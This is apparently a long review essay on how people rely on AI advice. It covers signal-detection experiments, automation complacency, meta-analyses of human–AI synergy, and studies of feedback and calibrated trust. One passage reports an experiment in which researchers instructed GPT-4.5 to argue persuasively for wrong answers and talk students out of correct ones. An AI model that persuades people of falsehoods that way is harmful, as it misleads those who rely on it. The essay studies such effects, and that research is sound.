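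All of this assumes that the person and the aid make mistakes independently. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the person and the aid often receive related information, which lowers the possible benefit. For example, a blurred scan may mislead both the doctor and the AI. But the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases, in which people and AI models made systematically different errors. These errors cancelled out, so groups that included both were more accurate than either kind alone.

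So a person can have something to add even to a very good AI, but combining the two opinions is difficult. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that synergy is well documented when a statistical rule combines independent judgments from people and AI. It is much less reliable when a person sees the AI's advice and has to decide what to do with it.

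### What people do with a 93%-reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to the ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the main colour, so the difference was slight. On some trials, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, practised with it for 50 trials, and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

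Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had copied the aid's answer on every trial, and an ideal user would have done better still. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54 on average, but this was still 0.69 below the result of ideal cutoffs and 0.29 below that of the person or the aid alone, whichever was better. Participants did do better than they would have by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid.

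Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction after the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. If the screener with the 93% aid in the earlier example makes only half the ideal shift, the screener corrects 45% of the aid's errors, compared with 16% under the full shift. But the screener also overrides 5% of the aid's right answers, which are 14 times as common as its errors. Joint accuracy falls to 91.5%, which is worse than the aid alone.

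The better aid is still worth having. With the 77% aid and half the ideal shift, the same screener would reach only 82%, so raising the aid's accuracy by 16 points raises joint accuracy by about nine. But the screener's own contribution, compared with the aid alone, falls from plus five points to minus two.

Another explanation fits the data about equally well. Each participant may have sided with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they were of their own answer. Bartlett and McCarley found this less plausible because the share would have to range from almost none to almost all across participants, with no typical value. Under either explanation, people gave a very good aid too little weight.

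In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, so participants could have followed its strong answers and questioned its weak ones. They did no better than participants who saw only the colour. A points system for right and wrong answers made no clear difference either. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018), a doctoral thesis, reports later experiments with confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. Performance remained far below the ideal with all of them. The problem may be specific to working with machines, since McCarley (2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than people and the aid did.

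People can fall further short of the best performance possible with an aid when the aid is more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. Yet people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid, because the best way to use it is to more or less ignore it, and they used the reliable aids much less efficiently. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found the same pattern among 127 people, who fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

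Meyer and Kuchar found a similar tendency in older experiments: people gave too much weight to useless warnings and too little to good ones. They also calculated the effect of each mistake. Trusting a weak aid too much can make a person's decisions worse than they would be without it, whereas trusting it too little does no harm. With a strong aid, trusting it too little makes the pair perform worse than the aid alone. When the person and the aid are about equally good, neither mistake makes decisions much worse than leaving them to one of the two.

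The participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments were mostly young adults recruited through a university for a single 45-minute session, and nothing important depended on their answers. They were still paying attention, and they relied too little on a good aid. Someone who has worked with a reliable system for months may instead stop checking it.

### When a less accurate system is the better choice

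If a user ignores an AI's advice in certain cases, its accuracy in those cases makes no difference to the result. Some of the researchers behind the LSAT experiment built a training method on this observation. In the model that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, used, the AI gives a recommendation and a confidence level. The user either accepts the recommendation at once or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs *m* points, and solving a case costs *e* points of effort. A rational user who solves cases correctly with probability *h* accepts the recommendation whenever:

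confidence ≥ *h* − *e* / (1 + *m*)

For a user who always solves cases correctly, with *m* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Such a user might work through 100 cases with either of two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among cases above the threshold | 50 of 50 | 67 of 70 |
| Right answers among cases below the threshold | 35 of 50 | 15 of 30 |
| System accuracy | 85% | 82% |
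| Cases the user must solve | 50 | 30 |
| Joint accuracy | 100% | 97% |
| Team score | 75 | 79 |

Ordinary training optimises for accuracy, so it would favour System A. System B has the higher team score because it saves the user work on 20 cases, which gains 10 points, and adds only three mistakes, which lose 6. But its joint accuracy is lower. This measure of team performance includes the user's time, so a hospital that cared only about correct diagnoses would still choose System A.

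Bansal and colleagues trained models on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained some models for accuracy and others for the team's expected score. The models trained for the team were typically less accurate on uncertain cases but gave more high-confidence answers. Their expected scores were usually higher, but an expected score depends on the confidence the model assigns to the right answer. When the researchers counted which decisions were right, the team's score fell on all four real datasets. With the simpler type of model, the expected score on the hospital data rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

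The principle is sound, but these results don't show that the training method works in practice. The users were also simulated, and they responded perfectly to the AI's confidence. People in the dot experiments made little or no use of similar information.

Better evidence comes from professionals doing realistic work. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators mark every face in a set of 30-second videos, the step before blurring the faces. One missed face can reveal a person's identity, so misses are worse than false alarms. A third of the annotators worked without AI, a third had a "restrained" AI that marked only high-confidence faces, and a third had a "zealous" AI that also marked doubtful ones. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the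 share of faces an annotator marked with the share of their marks that were correct.

| | AI alone (F1) | Final result (F1) | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous AI was the less accurate of the two, but annotators using it reached the same final score in 20% less time and missed fewer faces. Much as with the loose alarm, this is because an annotator can delete a false track with two clicks, but may have to draw a box around a missed face and adjust it through many frames.

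The researchers then took the AI away for another 12 videos. Annotators who had used the restrained AI were slower than both other groups and missed more faces than those who had used the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that these annotators had come to accept the restrained AI's incomplete marking as good enough.

The zealous AI also had an advantage in its tracking software. Both systems used the same face detector, but the researchers designed the zealous system's tracker around the habits of annotators they had watched in pilot sessions, while the restrained system used a tracker intended for fully automatic work. Some of the time saved may therefore come from the better tracker and not from over-flagging.

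Over-flagging also makes sense only when false alarms are easy to dismiss and misses do serious harm. In a simulated baggage-screening task with a 95%-reliable aid, Bartlett found no evidence that the aid's false alarms hurt people's performance more than its misses did. A designer has to find out how badly each kind of error affects the user in the particular job.

### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate what happens on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap between the two sets.

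Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This puts experiments that measured accuracy, speed or quality on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person working with AI does better than about 70% of people working without it.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
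|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI improves people's results, but the person and the AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The margins of error for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and the two analyses cover different systems and tasks, so the change is not evidence that people have become worse at using AI. In some experiments the person was more accurate than the AI, so a negative figure does not mean that the AI should decide alone.

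Whether the person or the AI is better alone matters a great deal. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was 0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show both outcomes with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, more than either achieved alone. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%.

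Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The signal detection experiments offer a simpler explanation, which could also be true. People who give advice too little weight end up about as accurate as they would be alone. They therefore fall only slightly short of the accuracy they could reach with the AI's help when they are more accurate than the AI, but far short when the AI is more accurate.

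A stronger AI tends to help the person more. The 2024 analysis found augmentation of 0.74 in experiments where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, and the 2026 analysis also found larger gains in such experiments. But both analyses compared different experiments, not versions of one system with the same users.

The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as text or images, although the positive figure could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, results were better on both measures when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the job. People also gained more when the AI's output came with an explanation, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect from explanations. The 2026 analysis tested many such factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests,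 and it treats the results as ideas for future experiments.

The 2026 synergy figure rests on 171 results from 54 experiments, much less evidence than the total of 1,955 suggests, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the figure shrinks to −0.20 but stays clearly negative. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital or office.

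AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but describe these checks as too small to be a formal test of reliability. A second AI from a different developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from the 30 papers whose data it checked.

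Berger and colleagues object that the typical experiment gives people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis told participants in any condition whether their answers had been right. Synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Feedback alone is evidently not always enough, since participants in the dot experiments received it after every answer and still did worse than the aid.

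## How people cut their own effort when the system is good

In the dot experiments, people could form their own opinion at a glance. Checking a diagnosis or a contract takes much longer, and when the advice is nearly always right, most checks find nothing. A sensible worker may therefore check less as the system improves. If checking falls fast enough, the person and the AI together make more mistakes with the better system than with the worse one.

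### A worker who can pay for the right answer

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, built a simple model of this. A recruiter has to decide whether to interview a candidate, who is either good or bad. A machine gives the candidate a score *x* between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and bad ones low, and the machine's precision, *k*, determines how strongly:

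density of scores among good candidates = *k* × *x*^(*k* − 1)

density of scores among bad candidates = *k* × (1 − *x*)^(*k* − 1)

When *k* is 1, all scores are equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As *k* grows, good candidates crowd towards 1 and bad ones towards 0. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with a particular score is one of them:

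P(good) = *x*^(*k* − 1) / (*x*^(*k* − 1) + (1 − *x*)^(*k* − 1))

As in Bansal and colleagues' model, the recruiter either accepts the machine's answer or studies the application. Here a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Studying an application always reveals the right answer, but the effort subtracts *C*, which is less than 1/2, so studying yields 1 − *C* for certain. The recruiter therefore studies an application only when P(good) lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

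Suppose *C* is 0.2. The recruiter then studies only candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%. The lower limit corresponds to a cutoff score, *x*₀:

*x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀) = (1/4)^(1/(*k* − 1))

The recruiter rejects everyone below *x*₀ without further study and, by symmetry, interviews everyone above 1 − *x*₀. The recruiter errs only on good candidates in the first group and bad ones in the second. Their share of all candidates, the joint error, is *x*₀^*k*. When *k* is 2, for example, *x*₀ is 0.2 and the joint error is 0.2², or 4%.

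| Precision (*k*) | Machine alone | Applications studied | Machine's errors corrected | Joint accuracy | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 96% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 84% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 76% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 61% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 65% to 82% triples the joint error rate of the recruiter and the machine, from 1.4% to 4.3%. Joint accuracy is lowest when the machine is right about 80% of the time. It rises again as the machine improves further, because there are fewer machine errors for the recruiter to correct. Even at the lowest point, the two together do far better than the machine alone.

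The last column is the recruiter's accuracy minus the effort of studying, and it increases with each row. From the recruiter's point of view nothing has gone wrong, since they lose a little accuracy and gain a lot of free time. This harms people who care more about errors than the recruiter does, such as the employer or a rejected applicant. Between the first two rows, the recruiter saves 0.06 in effort and makes 2.6 more mistakes per 100 candidates. Someone who counts the effort equally but minds each mistake more than about 2.3 times as much as the recruiter does would prefer the machine that is right 65% of the time.

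Assuming that effort guarantees a correct answer makes the effect look neater than it would be in practice. Suppose instead that a recruiter who studies an application ignores the score and is right 90% of the time, for the same effort. Joint accuracy is then 90% with a useless machine, falls to about 87% with one that is right 65% or 75% of the time, and reaches 98% with the best machine in the table. Dell'Acqua notes that a more realistic model would produce a J-shaped curve, with a dip but a much better result at the high end.

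The same assumption makes distrust look harmless. In the model, underestimating the machine leads a recruiter to study more applications and so make fewer mistakes. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model leaves out people who override a machine that is better than they are.

### What happened with real recruiters

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software job. The recruiters judged only whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an OECD survey of adults that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

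Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the right answer. Recruiters with an AI were told how accurate it was. All recruiters judged four applications alone, and those with an AI judged eight more with its help. After each of these applications, they learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below adjust for differences between recruiters.

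| | Followed the AI | Accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% AI | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% AI | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the worse AI (75%) were one percentage point more accurate than those with the better one (85%), a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for a real difference comes from a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale. Recruiters without AI averaged 7.08 on this measure. The 75% AI raised the average by 0.29 and the 85% AI by 0.08, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments).

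The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't fit the model well. In the model, people work hardest with no machine and less with each improvement. In the experiment, recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, and the less accurate AI made recruiters take longer. Recruiters in every group opened about the same number of sections of each application, so the extra time probably went into thinking about the same information.

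The table also allows a rough estimate of how recruiters handled right and wrong advice. Those with the 85% AI must have lost about 18 points of accuracy by overriding right advice and regained about 8 by correcting its errors. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. Even with an AI that they knew to be right more than 99% of the time, recruiters overrode about 15% of its recommendations. The same estimate suggests that recruiters corrected about half of the 85% AI's errors and nearly all of the 75% AI's. The theory predicts such a drop in checking, but people who were right only 72% of the time alone are unlikely to have corrected nearly all of an AI's errors, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

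In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins (2024) also points out that recruiters using the 85% accurate AI were only 74% accurate, and concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like this. Collins also objects to Dell'Acqua's instructions, which gave the percentages but also described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Any of these phrases could have caused the difference in results. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the result for time but not the one for accuracy.

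The AI's effect seemed to depend on the recruiter's experience. Among recruiters who described themselves as experienced in hiring, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 among the rest. The perfect AI helped experienced recruiters less (10.9 points against 16.8), apparently because they were more inclined to follow their own judgment. This pattern is plausible, since an expert's judgment adds more when the AI is less accurate, but both differences between the groups are small relative to their margins of error. The claim that recruiters learned to work better with the 75% AI has less support. Their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

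The experiment does not prove that better AI makes people careless, although it is often cited as proof. The evidence comes from one working paper and a single task that took about an hour, and in a fact-checking experiment the loss of effort was too small to matter. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the main experiment's results "clear and striking", although it adds that firms should design for attention instead of deploying worse AI.

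### When people misjudge the AI

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how good their AI was. Most workers have to guess, and Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled what happens when they guess wrong. A worker has a fixed number of hours to spend on projects. Each project takes some time to set up, then the AI attempts it, and the worker spends *t* hours reviewing the result. The longer the review, the likelier the worker is to rescue a failed attempt:

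chance that a project succeeds = 1 − (AI's failure rate) × e^(−*t*)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses *t* to maximise the total number of successes.

In the model, the worker knows how large the AI is but may misjudge how much its size improves its work. The table shows an invented case in which a worker has 100 hours to spend and each project takes one hour to set up. One worker judges the AI correctly, another thinks size helps twice as much as it does, and a third thinks it helps half as much. When the AI is right 30% of the time, the second worker believes it is right 51% of the time and the third believes 16%.

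| AI alone right | Successes, accurate belief | Successes, AI overestimated | Successes, AI underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 40.9 |

The worker who judges the AI's accuracy correctly achieves more successes with each improvement in the AI. The worker who underestimates it also gains, but more slowly. The worker who overestimates it stops reviewing altogether by the time the AI is right 30% of the time, and achieves less than with no AI at all. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox, and they prove that it occurs whenever the overestimate is large enough. As the AI improves further, it needs less review and output recovers.

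This seems to contradict Dell'Acqua, whose recruiter has accurate beliefs and still makes more mistakes with a better machine, but the two models measure different outcomes. In the example, the worker with accurate beliefs completes 47 projects without AI and 75 with the 40% AI, but the share that fails rises from 32% to 43%. Qi and Wang count successes, so they treat this as an improvement. In their model, a failed project wastes only the time spent on it, which may be reasonable for advertising copy but not for diagnoses. In both models, a better AI can raise the error rate even when everyone has accurate beliefs about it.

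Qi and Wang also consider the employer, who pays for each use of the AI and so wants more review per project than the worker chooses. In their model, correcting workers who overestimate the AI always raises profit, but correcting those who slightly underestimate it can lower profit because their extra caution benefits the employer. Paying people to stay vigilant may not be an easy alternative, since Bastani and Cachon found that more reliable AI can make vigilance harder to reward. Qi and Wang's results are all theoretical and rest on the assumption that the worker is as likely to rescue a hard project as an easy one.

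In the two earlier models, errors can rise as the AI improves, but *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a third in which they can stay the same. The worker chooses how many minutes to spend checking each draft, and the chance of missing an error falls steadily with time. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if nobody catches it. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best policy is to check each one for about 12 minutes. If only 1% do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves time without improving the final result, until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts contain an error and checking is no longer worthwhile.

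The difference comes from what the worker knows about each case. In Lijo's model all drafts look alike, so the worker spends the same time checking each one. Dell'Acqua's machine gives each case a score, which lets the recruiter skip high-confidence cases entirely. Lijo agrees with Qi and Wang about overestimation, though. A worker who believes that 1% of drafts contain errors when the true figure is 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, and people may behave differently. When the reviewer was told an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct.

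### Complacency before language models

Human-factors researchers who studied the same problem in cockpits call it complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on how to measure people's tendency towards it, describes it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, which results in failures. By this definition, Dell'Acqua's imaginary recruiter is complacent only if the employer decides how much checking is enough.

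*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

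When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So complacency in this experiment arose because people had other work to do and stopped watching the part that seemed predictable, not simply because they were bored or had too much faith in machines. This resembles Qi and Wang's worker, who takes time from review to start another project. It also suggests that a test in which participants only check the AI will make people look more careful than they are in a busy office.

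Later research linked complacency to high as well as constant reliability, and found it in both experts and novices. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. Lower reliability can therefore restore some, but not all, of people's attention.

### How much people check language models

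Language models such as ChatGPT have made it easier to measure whether people check AI answers, because researchers can record whether they open a source or run a test. People's own accounts of their habits are fairly reassuring. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify the information they get, and 51% said they do so selectively, for example when an answer seems odd or a mistake would matter.

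In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how often 12 students checked references while judging the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students checked most often with ChatGPT, but even then they hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They did not check more when a chatbot's references were worse. Twelve students are too few to say much about the differences between chatbots, and someone who already knows the answer has no need to open a source. But the students' whole task was to judge accuracy, so people may well check less in everyday use.

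Checking code takes more work, and the results are no better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits programs itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that the tests missed. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

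Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be the time it took to repair the fault, so it doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught the others. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent 62% of the task without touching the keyboard when they fixed a fault, against 43% when they missed it, which suggests that careful reading mattered more than typing. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would miss the time spent reading.

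The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so near-perfect accuracy doesn't explain why its users relaxed. Many seem to have relied on the passing tests. The experiment didn't vary how often the agent was right, so it can't show whether a better agent would have made people check less. The interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand with 12 other AI users offer a hint of this effect. One user described examining the AI's work at first and then handing tasks over once it seemed to be doing well.

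An obvious fault may keep people alert for little more than one task. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in task difficulty, but the second figure comes from just six people, so larger experiments would need to confirm it.

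## Showing people how well the system and they themselves perform

In Qi and Wang's model, the worker who overestimated the AI could end up worse off than with no AI at all. An obvious remedy is to show people how accurate the system is. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk reviewing the research, sets out the choice people face. Let pAI be a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and pself their estimate of the chance that they would be right alone. A right decision earns *R* and a wrong one costs *L*:

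value of following the AI = pAI × *R* − (1 − pAI) × *L*

value of deciding alone = pself × *R* − (1 − pself) × *L*

The expected payoff from following the AI minus the expected payoff from relying on one's own judgment is (pAI − pself) × (*R* + *L*), so a person should follow the AI whenever pAI is higher than pself, whatever the stakes. People can misjudge either probability, and researchers have tried four kinds of feedback to correct their estimates.

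| Feedback | Belief it is meant to correct | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| The system's overall accuracy | How often the AI is right in general | A percentage from earlier tests |
| The outcome of each case | How often the AI is right on this person's cases, and which kinds it gets wrong | The right answer, or what happened to the patient, after each decision |
| The person's own accuracy | How often the person would be right alone | A score, or practice questions with answers |
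| Failures in training | That the AI never fails, or fails only in obvious ways | Practice cases with wrong advice |

### The system's overall accuracy

Showing people a system's accuracy as a percentage changes what they do. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. All participants saw the same AI predictions. After 20 cases, a screen showed them their own score and the AI's, which was always 80%.

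Before participants saw the AI's score, those who had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% followed the AI more than the rest did. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, but only 1.4% once they had seen the score. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no clear difference, though a result from such a small bonus is weak evidence about decisions in medicine.

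In a further experiment with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied the AI score shown to participants halfway through. Participants followed the AI more when this score was higher, regardless of the accuracy stated at the start. An exploratory analysis of the earlier data suggests that people compared the AI's score with their own and followed it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in a single case did.

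People can use an AI's overall accuracy to decide how much to rely on it, but not to decide which advice to reject, because the figure is the same for every case. In the earlier invented example, the person switches to the AI's right answer in 10 of 20 cases and to its wrong answer in 4 of 10. Suppose seeing a high accuracy figure raises those numbers to 15 and 7. Joint accuracy then rises from 76% to 78%, but the person rejects only three of the ten wrong answers, down from six.

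Liao also concludes from the research that showing people an AI's accuracy changes how much they rely on it overall but does not help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve reliance or joint performance.

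The developer's figure may also be wrong for the cases at hand. He, Bharos and Gadiraju, in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, point out that models can perform differently on data unlike their training data. A hospital with older scanners or different patients therefore can't assume that the figure applies to it.

### The outcome of each case

Outcomes come from a person's own cases, so they avoid this problem, and they could also show people which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn from outcomes. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer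 either every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

In one experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation with a chatbot. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot persuaded students 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier ones, 80% if its record was mixed, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In another experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the chatbot's record made almost no difference to how often it persuaded them (90%, 88% and 89%).

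A third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or no feedback. This time, the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the chatbot was always wrong about it. The table shows how many students the chatbot talked out of their correct answer.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
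| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected students from the bad chatbot, but it also made them more likely to accept the good chatbot's one mistake. Each group had only about 50 students, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The chatbot also argued for its wrong answers as persuasively as it could. Far fewer students gave up a right answer when they saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer (with feedback, 25% after a perfect record and 6% after a bad one).

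Real systems are rarely always right or always wrong, so people have to adjust their beliefs gradually. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people simulated AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers compared these estimates with a version of Bayes' rule:

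new belief = (*S* × starting belief + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

Here *S* is the number of past cases the starting belief counts as. If someone starts at 80% and *S* is 10, one failure should lower the belief to 73% and one success should raise it to 82%. On average, participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief three to four points higher in the next. Someone who has seen a chatbot correct grammar well may therefore expect too much of its travel advice.

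In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data and found that participants left their estimate of the AI's accuracy unchanged 67% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it about as far as Bayes' rule recommends. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, because the recommended change may be too small to bother entering. By the tenth case, a person who still believes the AI is 80% accurate should raise their estimate by only one point after another success. But participants who kept the same estimate through all 30 cases ended up about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

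### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would use patients' outcomes to correct an AI. It analysed data from 105 doctors in one experiment and 118 in another, all recruited through an online survey platform. On average, they had more than ten years of experience. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw only this label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

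In both experiments, the patients' labels were unrelated to their chance of recovery. After the last patient, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers define effectiveness as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the right answer was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was 0.

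| | True effectiveness | Patients given the drug | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 50 | 89% | 69.5 |
| Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | 50 | 56% | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 0 | 78% | 67.6 |
| Experiment 2, "less sensitive" | 0 | 37% | 47.2 |

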